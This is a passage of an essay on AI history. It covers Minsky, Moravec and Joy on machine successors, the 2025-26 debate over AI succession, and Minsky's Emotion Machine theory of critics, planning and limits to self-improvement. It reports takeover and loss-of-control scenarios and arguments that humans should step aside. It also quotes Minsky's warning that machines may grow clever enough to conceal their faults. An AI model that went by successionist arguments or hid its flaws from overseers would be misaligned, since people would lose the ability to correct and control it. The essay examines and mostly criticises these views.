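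He then answers his title's question: "Yes, but they will be our children." He says that people owe their minds to every creature that took part in the struggle of evolution, and that it is people's job to make sure this work does not end in "meaningless waste".

### Replaced brains and newly built minds

Minsky reaches this answer by combining two plans. In one, artificial parts replace a living person's brain until nothing of the original is left, and in the other, engineers build a new mind that never belonged to anyone. He barely signals the shift between them, discussing replacement brains in one sentence and specially designed mind-children two sentences later.

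His reason for giving up "us" and "them" applies only to replacement, because a newly built mind has no history as a person. If every step of the replacement preserves a person's memories and purposes, there is good reason to consider the resulting machine the same person, just as someone of seventy is the same person as the child they once were.

Calling a machine a child does not give it a human childhood. Human children share their parents' biology and depend on them for years. In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky held that people acquire their ideals in infancy from those who raise them. But in the essay he points out that new brains "need not start out the way ours do, with so little knowledge". Designers who skipped infancy would need another way to give machines ideals.

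The essay contains two possible grounds for expecting machines to share human values. First, Minsky says that people think well because societies of agencies keep them from getting stuck, and that engineers could build such societies into computers once they understood them. But a machine like this might solve problems in a human way without sharing human aims, since people with the same kind of brain already have very different aims. Deliberate design is more promising. Minsky says that people can now shape what comes after them according to explicit plans and goals. Designers could use that power to pass on human values if they knew how and if whoever controlled the work wanted it. Minsky had warned in the *True Names* afterword that a design accident could put machines' goals ahead of ours, but he does not return to that warning here. It is reasonable to hope that "they will be our children",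 but the essay does not give grounds for predicting it.

So far, the most capable AI systems, as of 2026, are models that companies trained from scratch, and nobody has replaced a working human brain part by part. These models inherit something Minsky did not consider in the essay, because they learn from a vast amount of human writing. That writing contains ideas about honesty and kindness, but also about deceit, so it cannot by itself determine how a model will behave.

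### Moravec's version

Moravec (1994) took the idea much further in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*. He estimated from the circuits of the human retina that imitating a whole brain would take the power of a million personal computers of the time. He expected robots to reach human ability between 2030 and 2040, after stages comparable to reptiles, mammals and primates. Companies run entirely by robots would then do the work, and taxes on them would pay everyone a pension from birth.

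He also explained how people might keep control. They would build laws into the companies' software so that the companies would have no desire to cheat, and would require law-abiding companies to suppress outlaws. Only humans would vote. Anyone who wanted to become a machine without limits would have to give up their legal standing as a human and leave Earth.

These controls would weaken in space. Former humans, and companies whose parent firms had failed, would become what Moravec calls "Exes" and redesign themselves as they pleased. He expects most disputes between Exes to end in compromise, but one that fell behind would probably be eaten by its neighbours, who would reuse its materials and useful thoughts. He thinks the same may routinely happen to humans who stay on Earth too long before joining them. Minsky had presented deliberate design as a replacement for slow Darwinian evolution,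 but Moravec argues that designers cannot foresee enough to escape it and that "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter."

Moravec still expects decency among the Exes, because beings with very long lives and huge memories would avoid dealing with cheats. This gives them a good reason to be honest with one another, but less reason to be honest with humans, who by then would have little to trade.

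In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for *Wired*, the science-fiction writer Charles Platt asked Moravec about the outcome. Moravec thought the machines in space would eventually take over the Earth, and that this would be "swift and painless". He denied that it would be humanity's end, because the robots would be "a continuation of us", just as children continue their parents. His best argument for this goes back to his schooldays, when he asked at what point someone would stop being human if their neurons were replaced one at a time with man-made parts that did the same work. But that argument applies to people whose neurons are gradually replaced, and many of the machines in his story were never human.

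Platt also argues that those machines should keep many human values, because they will develop from human programming as a child grows from its parents' DNA. Moravec's own essay undermines this argument. He describes the principles at the core of each machine as its DNA, and says that selection will gradually change them. Selection has changed biological DNA so much that the descendants of the earliest living things include parasitic wasps as well as people.

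### Joy's reply

In April 2000 *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an attack on the whole programme by Bill Joy (2000), chief scientist and co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. One of the books that alarmed him was Moravec's *Robot*, which compares humans to the marsupials of South America. When a land bridge to North America rose, mammals from the north wiped out almost all of them within a few thousand years. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, robot industries would similarly drive up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. This could happen without any robot wishing people harm. Moravec thought that governments could delay it, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output.

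Joy doubts that even gradual replacement would preserve anyone. He thinks it far more likely that people who download themselves into machines would lose their humanity, and that the robots "would in no sense be our children". He does not explain why, and anyone who accepts Moravec's argument about neurons can disagree. He is more persuasive about design. He had spent his career trying to make software reliable and concluded that people tend to overestimate their ability to design things. If so, people should be wary of a plan that depends on giving a new mind the right values.

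Self-copying worried Joy most, because a bomb explodes only once but "one bot can become many". The same doubling that would give Minsky a billion assemblers in 30 weeks could turn a laboratory accident into a disaster for all life on Earth, as Drexler had warned in the 1980s. Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and give up some of the research behind them. He pointed to the United States' decision to give up biological weapons and to the 1972 treaty banning them. The treaty is a less encouraging precedent than he suggests, since the Soviet Union signed it and secretly continued a large weapons programme. As Joy admits, relinquishing robotics or nanotechnology would be harder still, because companies expect to make money from them. He also expected assemblers too soon, thinking them quite likely within 20 years.

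### The debate over a successor in 2025 and 2026

The best-known advocate of accepting AI as humanity's successor is now Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner who helped found reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession was inevitable for four reasons: no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

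Critics usually quote Sutton's starker remarks. In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he says that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he says that human consciousness "can go on without meat humans". He withdrew none of this in the interview, but he added that the successors might be augmented humans and that some outcomes would be bad.

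Sutton's reasons for welcoming succession are separate from his reasons for expecting it. He says that living things copy themselves without understanding how their intelligence works, whereas AIs will be able to understand and design one another. He thinks people should be proud of starting this. It seems to him that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring. He also thinks that humanity has a poor record and should not feel entitled to control the future just because it was here first. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) acknowledges the appeal of that view in a world full of injustice, but rejects it as an abdication of responsibility. Humanity's poor record is a reason to want change, but it is not evidence that a successor would do better.

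Patel accepted all four of Sutton's premises but was still not reassured. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, so regarding a successor as family does not make it safe to give it power. Someone who disliked the tsar still had reason to ask what kind of revolution would follow. Patel suggested treating AIs as good parents treat children, by teaching them to be honest and to refuse harmful requests without planning their whole lives. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach, and added that any change should be voluntary. That principle is hard to reconcile with his first premise, because if nobody can decide for humanity, nobody can consent on its behalf, and people who do not want a successor may get one anyway.

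Sutton's research also weakens the comparison with children. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he wants to design an agent whose mind "contains nothing specific to the world" and that learns from experience. He doesn't think language models will lead to superintelligence. His agent might learn human values by living among people, but it would start without what language models learn from human writing.

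Some powerful technologists share Sutton's attitude. The writer David A. Price calls them "cheerful apocalyptics", according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. They include Google's co-founder Larry Page, who held that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds, according to the extracts from Price's essay in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans. Musk did not say in that sentence what should happen to humans afterwards.

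A better argument for a successor starts from well-being. If the resources that support one person could support many contented digital minds, someone who wants the greatest total well-being should apparently prefer the digital minds. *Eigenism* (2026) objects that the same reasoning would favour a hundred trillion AIs with lives barely worth living over human civilisation, which suggests that total well-being leaves something out. It proposes that individuals matter most when they bring something irreplaceable to a community.

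This is a good reply to the idea of vast numbers of similar minds. It is a weaker reply to Dan Faggella, who holds that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside (summarised in Shapiro, 2026, *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*). A superior mind could be as irreplaceable as any person, so Faggella's critics have to argue that people already alive have claims that do not depend on how they compare with other minds.

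The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, separates the two plans that Minsky combined and objects to both. Torres argues that AIs built from scratch would displace humans like an invasive species, and that people who had turned themselves into machines would find ordinary humans useless and expensive and would not keep them around for long. But people do not keep only what is useful, and those who had changed might have parents and friends who had not. Moravec's argument about prices supports Torres better, because rising prices could drive ordinary humans out even if nobody wanted them gone.

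*The Memetics of AI Successionism* traces the view to people's need to relieve the tension they feel when they build something they think is dangerous. That may explain why some of them find the view attractive, but it does not show that they are wrong. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, objects more directly. He told Jacobin that what Page and Sutton want is "playing dice with humanity's future". If humanity hands over power to a successor with bad values, it may never get another chance, whereas a delay leaves the choice open. The natural reply is Sutton's first premise, because a delay works only if every capable developer keeps to it.

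Other people accept rule by AI without welcoming it. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a man at a large AI company who expected a superintelligence, he hoped a benevolent one, to govern humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he saw no other option, and he most feared that everyone might die. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that humanity could lose control if people willingly stopped setting its goals. Minsky asked who should decide the attributes of our mind-children, and in that case the mind-children could end up deciding for themselves.

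## The Emotion Machine (2006) and the limits of self-improvement

In *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2006) considers what decides which of a mind's many parts should be working at a given moment, a question he had left vague twenty years earlier in *The Society of Mind*. He now calls these parts "resources" instead of agents, and argues that they are selected in the same way whether a person is angry or doing algebra. He had posted drafts of the chapters online for comment in July 2005, with a warning that they would change.

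### Emotions as ways to think

Minsky argues that many emotions take something away from plain thought, whereas people often suppose that emotions add to it, as an artist adds colour to a black-and-white drawing. Anger switches on resources for reacting fast and hard, and switches off those for planning ahead and sympathising. Infatuation switches off the resources for noticing another person's faults. In a talk printed two years later, Minsky (2008) had his wife, Gloria Rudisch, read out the book's example of Charles, who says of his sweetheart that there is nothing he wouldn't do for her. In the book, Minsky translates this as an admission that Charles has given up most of his usual goals.

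Minsky treats becoming angry and deciding to reason by analogy as the same sort of event. In both, the brain turns some resources on and others off, and he calls each resulting arrangement a "Way to Think". The brain makes this switch using critics, which recognise a kind of problem, and selectors, which turn on a way of thinking suited to it. *Thinking* (Minsky, 2005), a draft chapter, gives sample rules: if a problem seems familiar, look for an analogy; if unfamiliar, describe it differently; if too difficult, divide it; if nothing works, ask someone for help.

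When several critics respond at once, the mind could follow the one with the highest priority, the strongest arousal, or the most specific advice, but Minsky expects such simple policies to fail in complicated cases. He therefore adds critics that watch other critics. A higher critic prompts a more detailed description of the problem when too many critics respond, and a more abstract one when too few do.

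He tests the idea on a patient whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio called Elliot. After surgeons removed a tumour and parts of his frontal lobes, Elliot still seemed intelligent, but when asked to sort documents he might spend the whole day reading one. He also showed no sadness or impatience. Damasio suggested that the loss of emotion had damaged his decisions. Minsky suggests the reverse, that Elliot had lost critics, or their connections, and so could no longer switch into emotional states. Both explanations fit the case, because one injury would produce both symptoms. To tell them apart, a researcher would need a patient who had lost one ability and kept the other.

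### Joan crosses the road

Minsky arranges the mind's resources in six levels, which he illustrates with a story in the draft chapter *Levels of Mental Activities* (Minsky, 2005). Joan is partway across a street, on her way to deliver a report, when she hears a sound and turns her head. Turning towards a sound is an instinctive reaction, the lowest level. She sees a car coming quickly, and her response is partly a learned reaction, since nobody is born knowing about cars.

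She then has to deliberate about whether to go on or go back. Minsky supposes that she uses three-part rules, each containing a situation, an action and a likely result. She can predict from these rules that retreating will make her a little later, while crossing will get her there slightly earlier but may get her hurt. This lets her imagine both actions before taking either, and she decides to run across.

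Once across, she thinks about her decision, which is reflection. She had judged that being late was worse than a small chance of being hit, but had forgotten that her injured knee made the chance larger. When she then calls herself reckless, she is judging the person who made the decision, and this self-reflection requires some model of herself. Finally, she wonders what her friends would have thought of her. Minsky calls this self-conscious reflection, because she is comparing what she did with her ideals.

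The upper levels extend the B-brain of the earlier book, as each describes and reacts to what lower levels have recently done. They mostly become active when the usual methods fail. For example, Joan doesn't think about walking until her knee gives her trouble.

An imaginary psychologist in the chapter objects that reflection is just deliberation about deliberation. Minsky agrees that the boundaries between the levels are indistinct, and in the 2008 talk he said that people probably didn't need to separate reflection from self-reflection. He kept the extra levels because he thought psychologists had gone wrong by copying physicists' search for the simplest theory. A brain has hundreds of specialised parts, so he wanted a theory with room for additions. Leaving that room is reasonable advice for someone building a machine, but it makes the theory harder to test because a defender can always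 add a level to explain an awkward result.

### Searching for a plan

Deliberation takes a lot of searching when a plan has many steps. A plan with 20 steps and two choices at each has 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible paths. Minsky's first trick is to search forward from the start and backward from the goal at the same time. The two searches meet after ten steps each, so together they cover 2 × 2<sup>10</sup> = 2,048 paths, about 500 times fewer.

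A planner who can guess the halfway point does better still. Each half is a ten-step problem that two five-step searches can solve. That makes four searches of 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 paths each, or 128 paths in total, about 8,000 times fewer than the original million.

Minsky adds that the planner would still be ahead even if it made 50 guesses before the right one. Fifty guesses mean searching 6,400 paths, far fewer than a million but about three times as many as a search from both ends without guessing. Guessing beats that simpler method only if the planner finds the midpoint in fewer than 16 tries. Minsky also points out that the backward search has to branch as little as the forward one. If each situation could have arisen in four ways instead of two, the ten backward steps alone would produce 4<sup>10</sup> paths, or about a million, as many as in the original search.

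The quality of the guesses therefore matters a great deal. Early AI researchers looked for technical methods to reduce the number of trials, but Minsky thought it had become more important to find out where good guesses come from. He believed they come from common sense, especially from analogies with problems the planner has already solved. Someone planning a journey to another continent immediately assumes it will go through an airport, and never considers the millions of routes that begin by walking in some other direction.

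### Why no part should take over

Another imaginary reader complains that the six levels include no place that oversees the rest. Minsky calls this a real dilemma. A system this complex has to manage itself somehow, or it would skip from one activity to the next. But if all control were in one place, a single mistake could ruin everything.

*The Self* (Minsky, 2005), the draft of the book's last chapter, describes what might go wrong if one part of a mind gained too much power. The most original case concerns credit assignment, in which a mind works out which of its earlier choices led to a success. A way of thinking that controlled this process could give itself the credit and "could make itself grow beyond bound". A resource that could always enforce its own goals would keep the rest of the mind constantly serving it. Minsky also repeats his earlier warning about a part that could switch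 off sleep or hunger.

Minsky thinks milder versions are common. He calls them "mental parasites", sets of ideas that occupy a mind, push out competing ideas and spread to other people. In the draft on thinking, he compares a destructive new goal to a malignancy that takes over more and more of a person's resources. He supposes that many people in human history were taken over completely and that their genes did not spread because they were not versatile enough.

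Minsky compares a mind with a company to explain why too little central control is also dangerous. In what he calls the Pinnacle Paradox, as an organisation grows more complex, its chief executive understands it less and has to place more trust in subordinates' decisions. A company can hire more people when it takes on more work, but a brain cannot yet expand, so when it works on all the parts of a job at once, each part may lack resources it needs.

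A machine could escape this shortage by adding hardware, but growth would make the Pinnacle Paradox worse. The part that held the machine's overall goal would have less and less information about how the other parts were pursuing it. Minsky mentions in a note that a brain differs from a company in one important way, because employees want higher pay, which reduces the firm's profit, whereas the parts of a brain do not have personal interests of this kind. Designers might give every part of a machine exactly the same goal, but the executive part could still fail to detect the other parts' mistakes.

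The paradox applies more directly to the people who run such a machine. They oversee its highest part but cannot expand their own brains to keep up with it.

### One fixed goal

Many later arguments about superintelligence assume a machine that pursues a single unchanging goal, like the perfect chess player Minsky mentioned to Drexler. In the terms of *The Emotion Machine*, this is a mind in which one resource dominates the others. Minsky regards that as a disorder, and one might conclude that a really intelligent machine would not have it.

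His theory does not support that conclusion. He shows why a versatile mind needs many *methods*, so that it can switch when one fails, but a mind can use many methods to pursue one goal. A machine whose only goal was to play chess could still reason by analogy, divide problems and ask for help. It could even have alarms like hunger and pain that interrupted its work when its power supply ran low, since it cannot play without power.

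Minsky's other reason is that, over many generations, natural selection removed people whom one goal had taken over. This doesn't apply to a newly built machine, which has no such history and which its makers may test for only a few months. If complex minds naturally fail in this way, engineers have more reason to worry about it in machines than in people.

Minsky gave a better reason to doubt the fixed goal in a passage he reused from his earlier paper on jokes. He expected machines that examine themselves to run into trouble when they questioned their highest goals, because nobody can decide whether a goal is worthwhile without already knowing what is worthwhile. Parents teach children to put such questions aside. A machine that did not might reason in circles or drift to another aim. Omohundro's argument about AI "drives" implies instead that a machine would protect its present goal. The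 two arguments differ over the standard a machine uses to judge a goal. The goal will survive if the machine judges it by that same goal, but it may not if the machine uses some other part of its mind, as a person does.

### Why self-improvement might slow down

Minsky had predicted in 1966 that machines able to improve themselves would begin to evolve rapidly. By 2005 he was paying more attention to the obstacles. The draft chapter *Common Sense* (Minsky, 2005) considers the "baby-machine", an old proposal to build a simple learner and let it educate itself. Alan Turing had suggested such a machine, and had expected an intelligent experimenter to improve it faster than natural selection could. According to Minsky, several projects that tried this made progress at first and then stalled. He suspected they stalled because the programs failed to invent good new ways to represent what they knew.

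He gives three general reasons why improvement gets harder:

- Under the Optimization Paradox, the better a system already works, the more likely any change is to make it worse.
- Under the Investment Principle, the better a method works, the more a mind relies on it and the less it develops alternatives, which at first give poorer results.
- Under the Parallel Processing Paradox, the more a system's parts interact, the more likely a change is to have serious side effects.

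Minsky gave Web of Stories the example of a gene that works in both the heart and the brain. A mutation that helps the heart pump more blood will probably make some part of the brain a little less efficient. The risk of such side effects grows quickly with the number of connections. If a change has a 5% chance of harming each part it touches, the chance that it harms none is about 60% with 10 parts but only 8% with 50. Minsky thinks this is why bodies have organs, which can change internally without much effect on one another, and he recommends dividing machines in the same way.

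These are good explanations of why evolution is slow. They apply less strongly to a machine that can test a change on a copy of itself and delete the copy if the test goes badly, since an animal cannot return to its previous genes. The remaining danger is that the tests miss a fault. Minsky warns that most changes to a large system introduce mistakes that appear only when the system moves to a different environment.

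Minsky also did not think the obstacles were permanent. In another draft chapter, *Resourcefulness*, Minsky (2005) observes that programs stored in a computer can change themselves, so the machine "can keep extending its own abilities". He rejected only baby-machines that start from scratch. He argued that a human baby begins with intricate machinery for learning new ways to think, and he suggested that anyone who doubts this try teaching a kitten to read.

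Self-improvement speeds up only if a system's research skill grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement. Suppose that each improvement makes the system twice as good at research but makes the next improvement one and a half times as hard to find. Each step then takes three quarters as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If the next improvement is three times as hard to find, each step takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows. Minsky's paradoxes are reasons to expect the difficulty to rise, but they do not show that it will rise faster than the skill. Testing how well a machine does research would not settle the question either, because the test would not measure how much harder the next discovery had become.

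For flaws with no simple remedy, Minsky could suggest only adding more critics to supervise the parts that fail. In the 2008 talk he said that the first two or three hundred versions of a smart machine would be so full of bugs that people should not give them rights, however convincing they were. The published book, as quoted in Big Think's *Marvin Minsky*, says more darkly that new systems will keep surprising people with their flaws until they are "clever enough to conceal their faults from us". The corresponding passage in the July 2005 draft mentions unexpected flaws but not concealment. The addition is a problem for his remedy, since critics can correct only the faults they detect.

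### Reviews and the fate of the programme

The neurologist Richard Restak reviewed the book for *The Washington Post*. He admired how Minsky broke complicated mental activities into simpler elements but, according to the encyclopedia article *The Emotion Machine*, found him weaker at relating emotions to what happens in the brain. The criticism is fair, because the theory explains a patient's brain damage by the loss of critics that nobody has located. Minsky partly chose this weakness. He expected current beliefs about the brain to go out of date, so he avoided relying on them.

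Some early readers wanted an engineering specification and complained that they had bought a general discussion. But a fellow AI researcher regularly reread the book to keep sight of the goal of understanding how the mind works. Minsky also had doubts about the book's form. He told Web of Stories that when an author condenses ten important ideas into one chapter, the reader may come away with "one really not very good theory" of how they fit together.

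Minsky had hoped to change the direction of AI as well as explain the mind. In a 2003 speech he complained that the field had been "brain-dead" since the 1970s. He particularly objected to the time students spent on physical robots. He told Web of Stories that a laboratory robot might work for three hours a day, so one student needed six weeks for an experiment that would take five minutes in a simulation. He also thought that researchers had divided into camps, each with a favourite method, and that nobody could combine their programs.

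He proposed instead a shared architecture to which others could add critics and selectors. Push Singh, the student who had reviewed *The Society of Mind*, built a small prototype of the first three levels but died in 2006. Minsky went on teaching the model. In a problem set for his MIT course, he asked students to describe at least three pairs of critics and selectors they had used to solve the problem set itself (Minsky, 2007). In the 2008 talk he admitted he had found no funding and nobody with Singh's combination of abilities. He still hoped a research group could produce a working prototype in five or six years that could do some of what a four-year-old does.

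No such prototype appeared. In 2012, a neural network trained on more than a million labelled photographs won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and developers went on to build much larger networks that learned from text. Minsky had considered both neural networks and learning from text in the draft on common sense, and expected little from either. He thought that large neural networks, because they represent everything as numbers, would never become very clever unless someone gave them higher, reflective levels.

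Minsky argued that a machine could not find commonsense knowledge on the web, because people almost never write down what everyone knows. He imagined a children's story in which Mary, invited to Jack's party, wonders whether he would like a kite, then shakes her piggy bank and hears nothing. Readers understand, without being told, that she wants to buy him a present and has no money.

Language models now explain stories like this easily. Minsky was right that writers leave the knowledge out, but it still affects what they write next. Mary is more likely to ask her mother for money than to set off for the shop, and a network that learns to predict the next words in a vast number of stories predicts better if it learns why. Minsky had looked for common sense in explicit statements and overlooked how much a machine could infer from patterns in the rest of the text.

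Minsky also doubted that reinforcement could explain how people solve hard problems. Random trials would take far too long to produce a successful sequence of actions, and a reward does not show which features of the situation the learner should remember. Joan also could not have learned by trial and error that cars are dangerous, because a mistake would probably have killed her.

Developers got round the first difficulty in a way that fits Minsky's own argument about search. They first train a model on text, which gives it a great deal of common sense, and then use reinforcement to strengthen the lines of reasoning that lead to correct answers. The earlier training supplies good guesses, so the model is not choosing at random during reinforcement. Such models also often stop in the middle of a problem, identify a mistake and try another approach, much as Minsky's reflective critics would,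 though nobody designed those critics as separate parts. Minsky wanted researchers to catalogue the kinds of problem a mind recognises and the ways of thinking it switches to, but the developers of large networks got much of that behaviour through training, without the catalogue.
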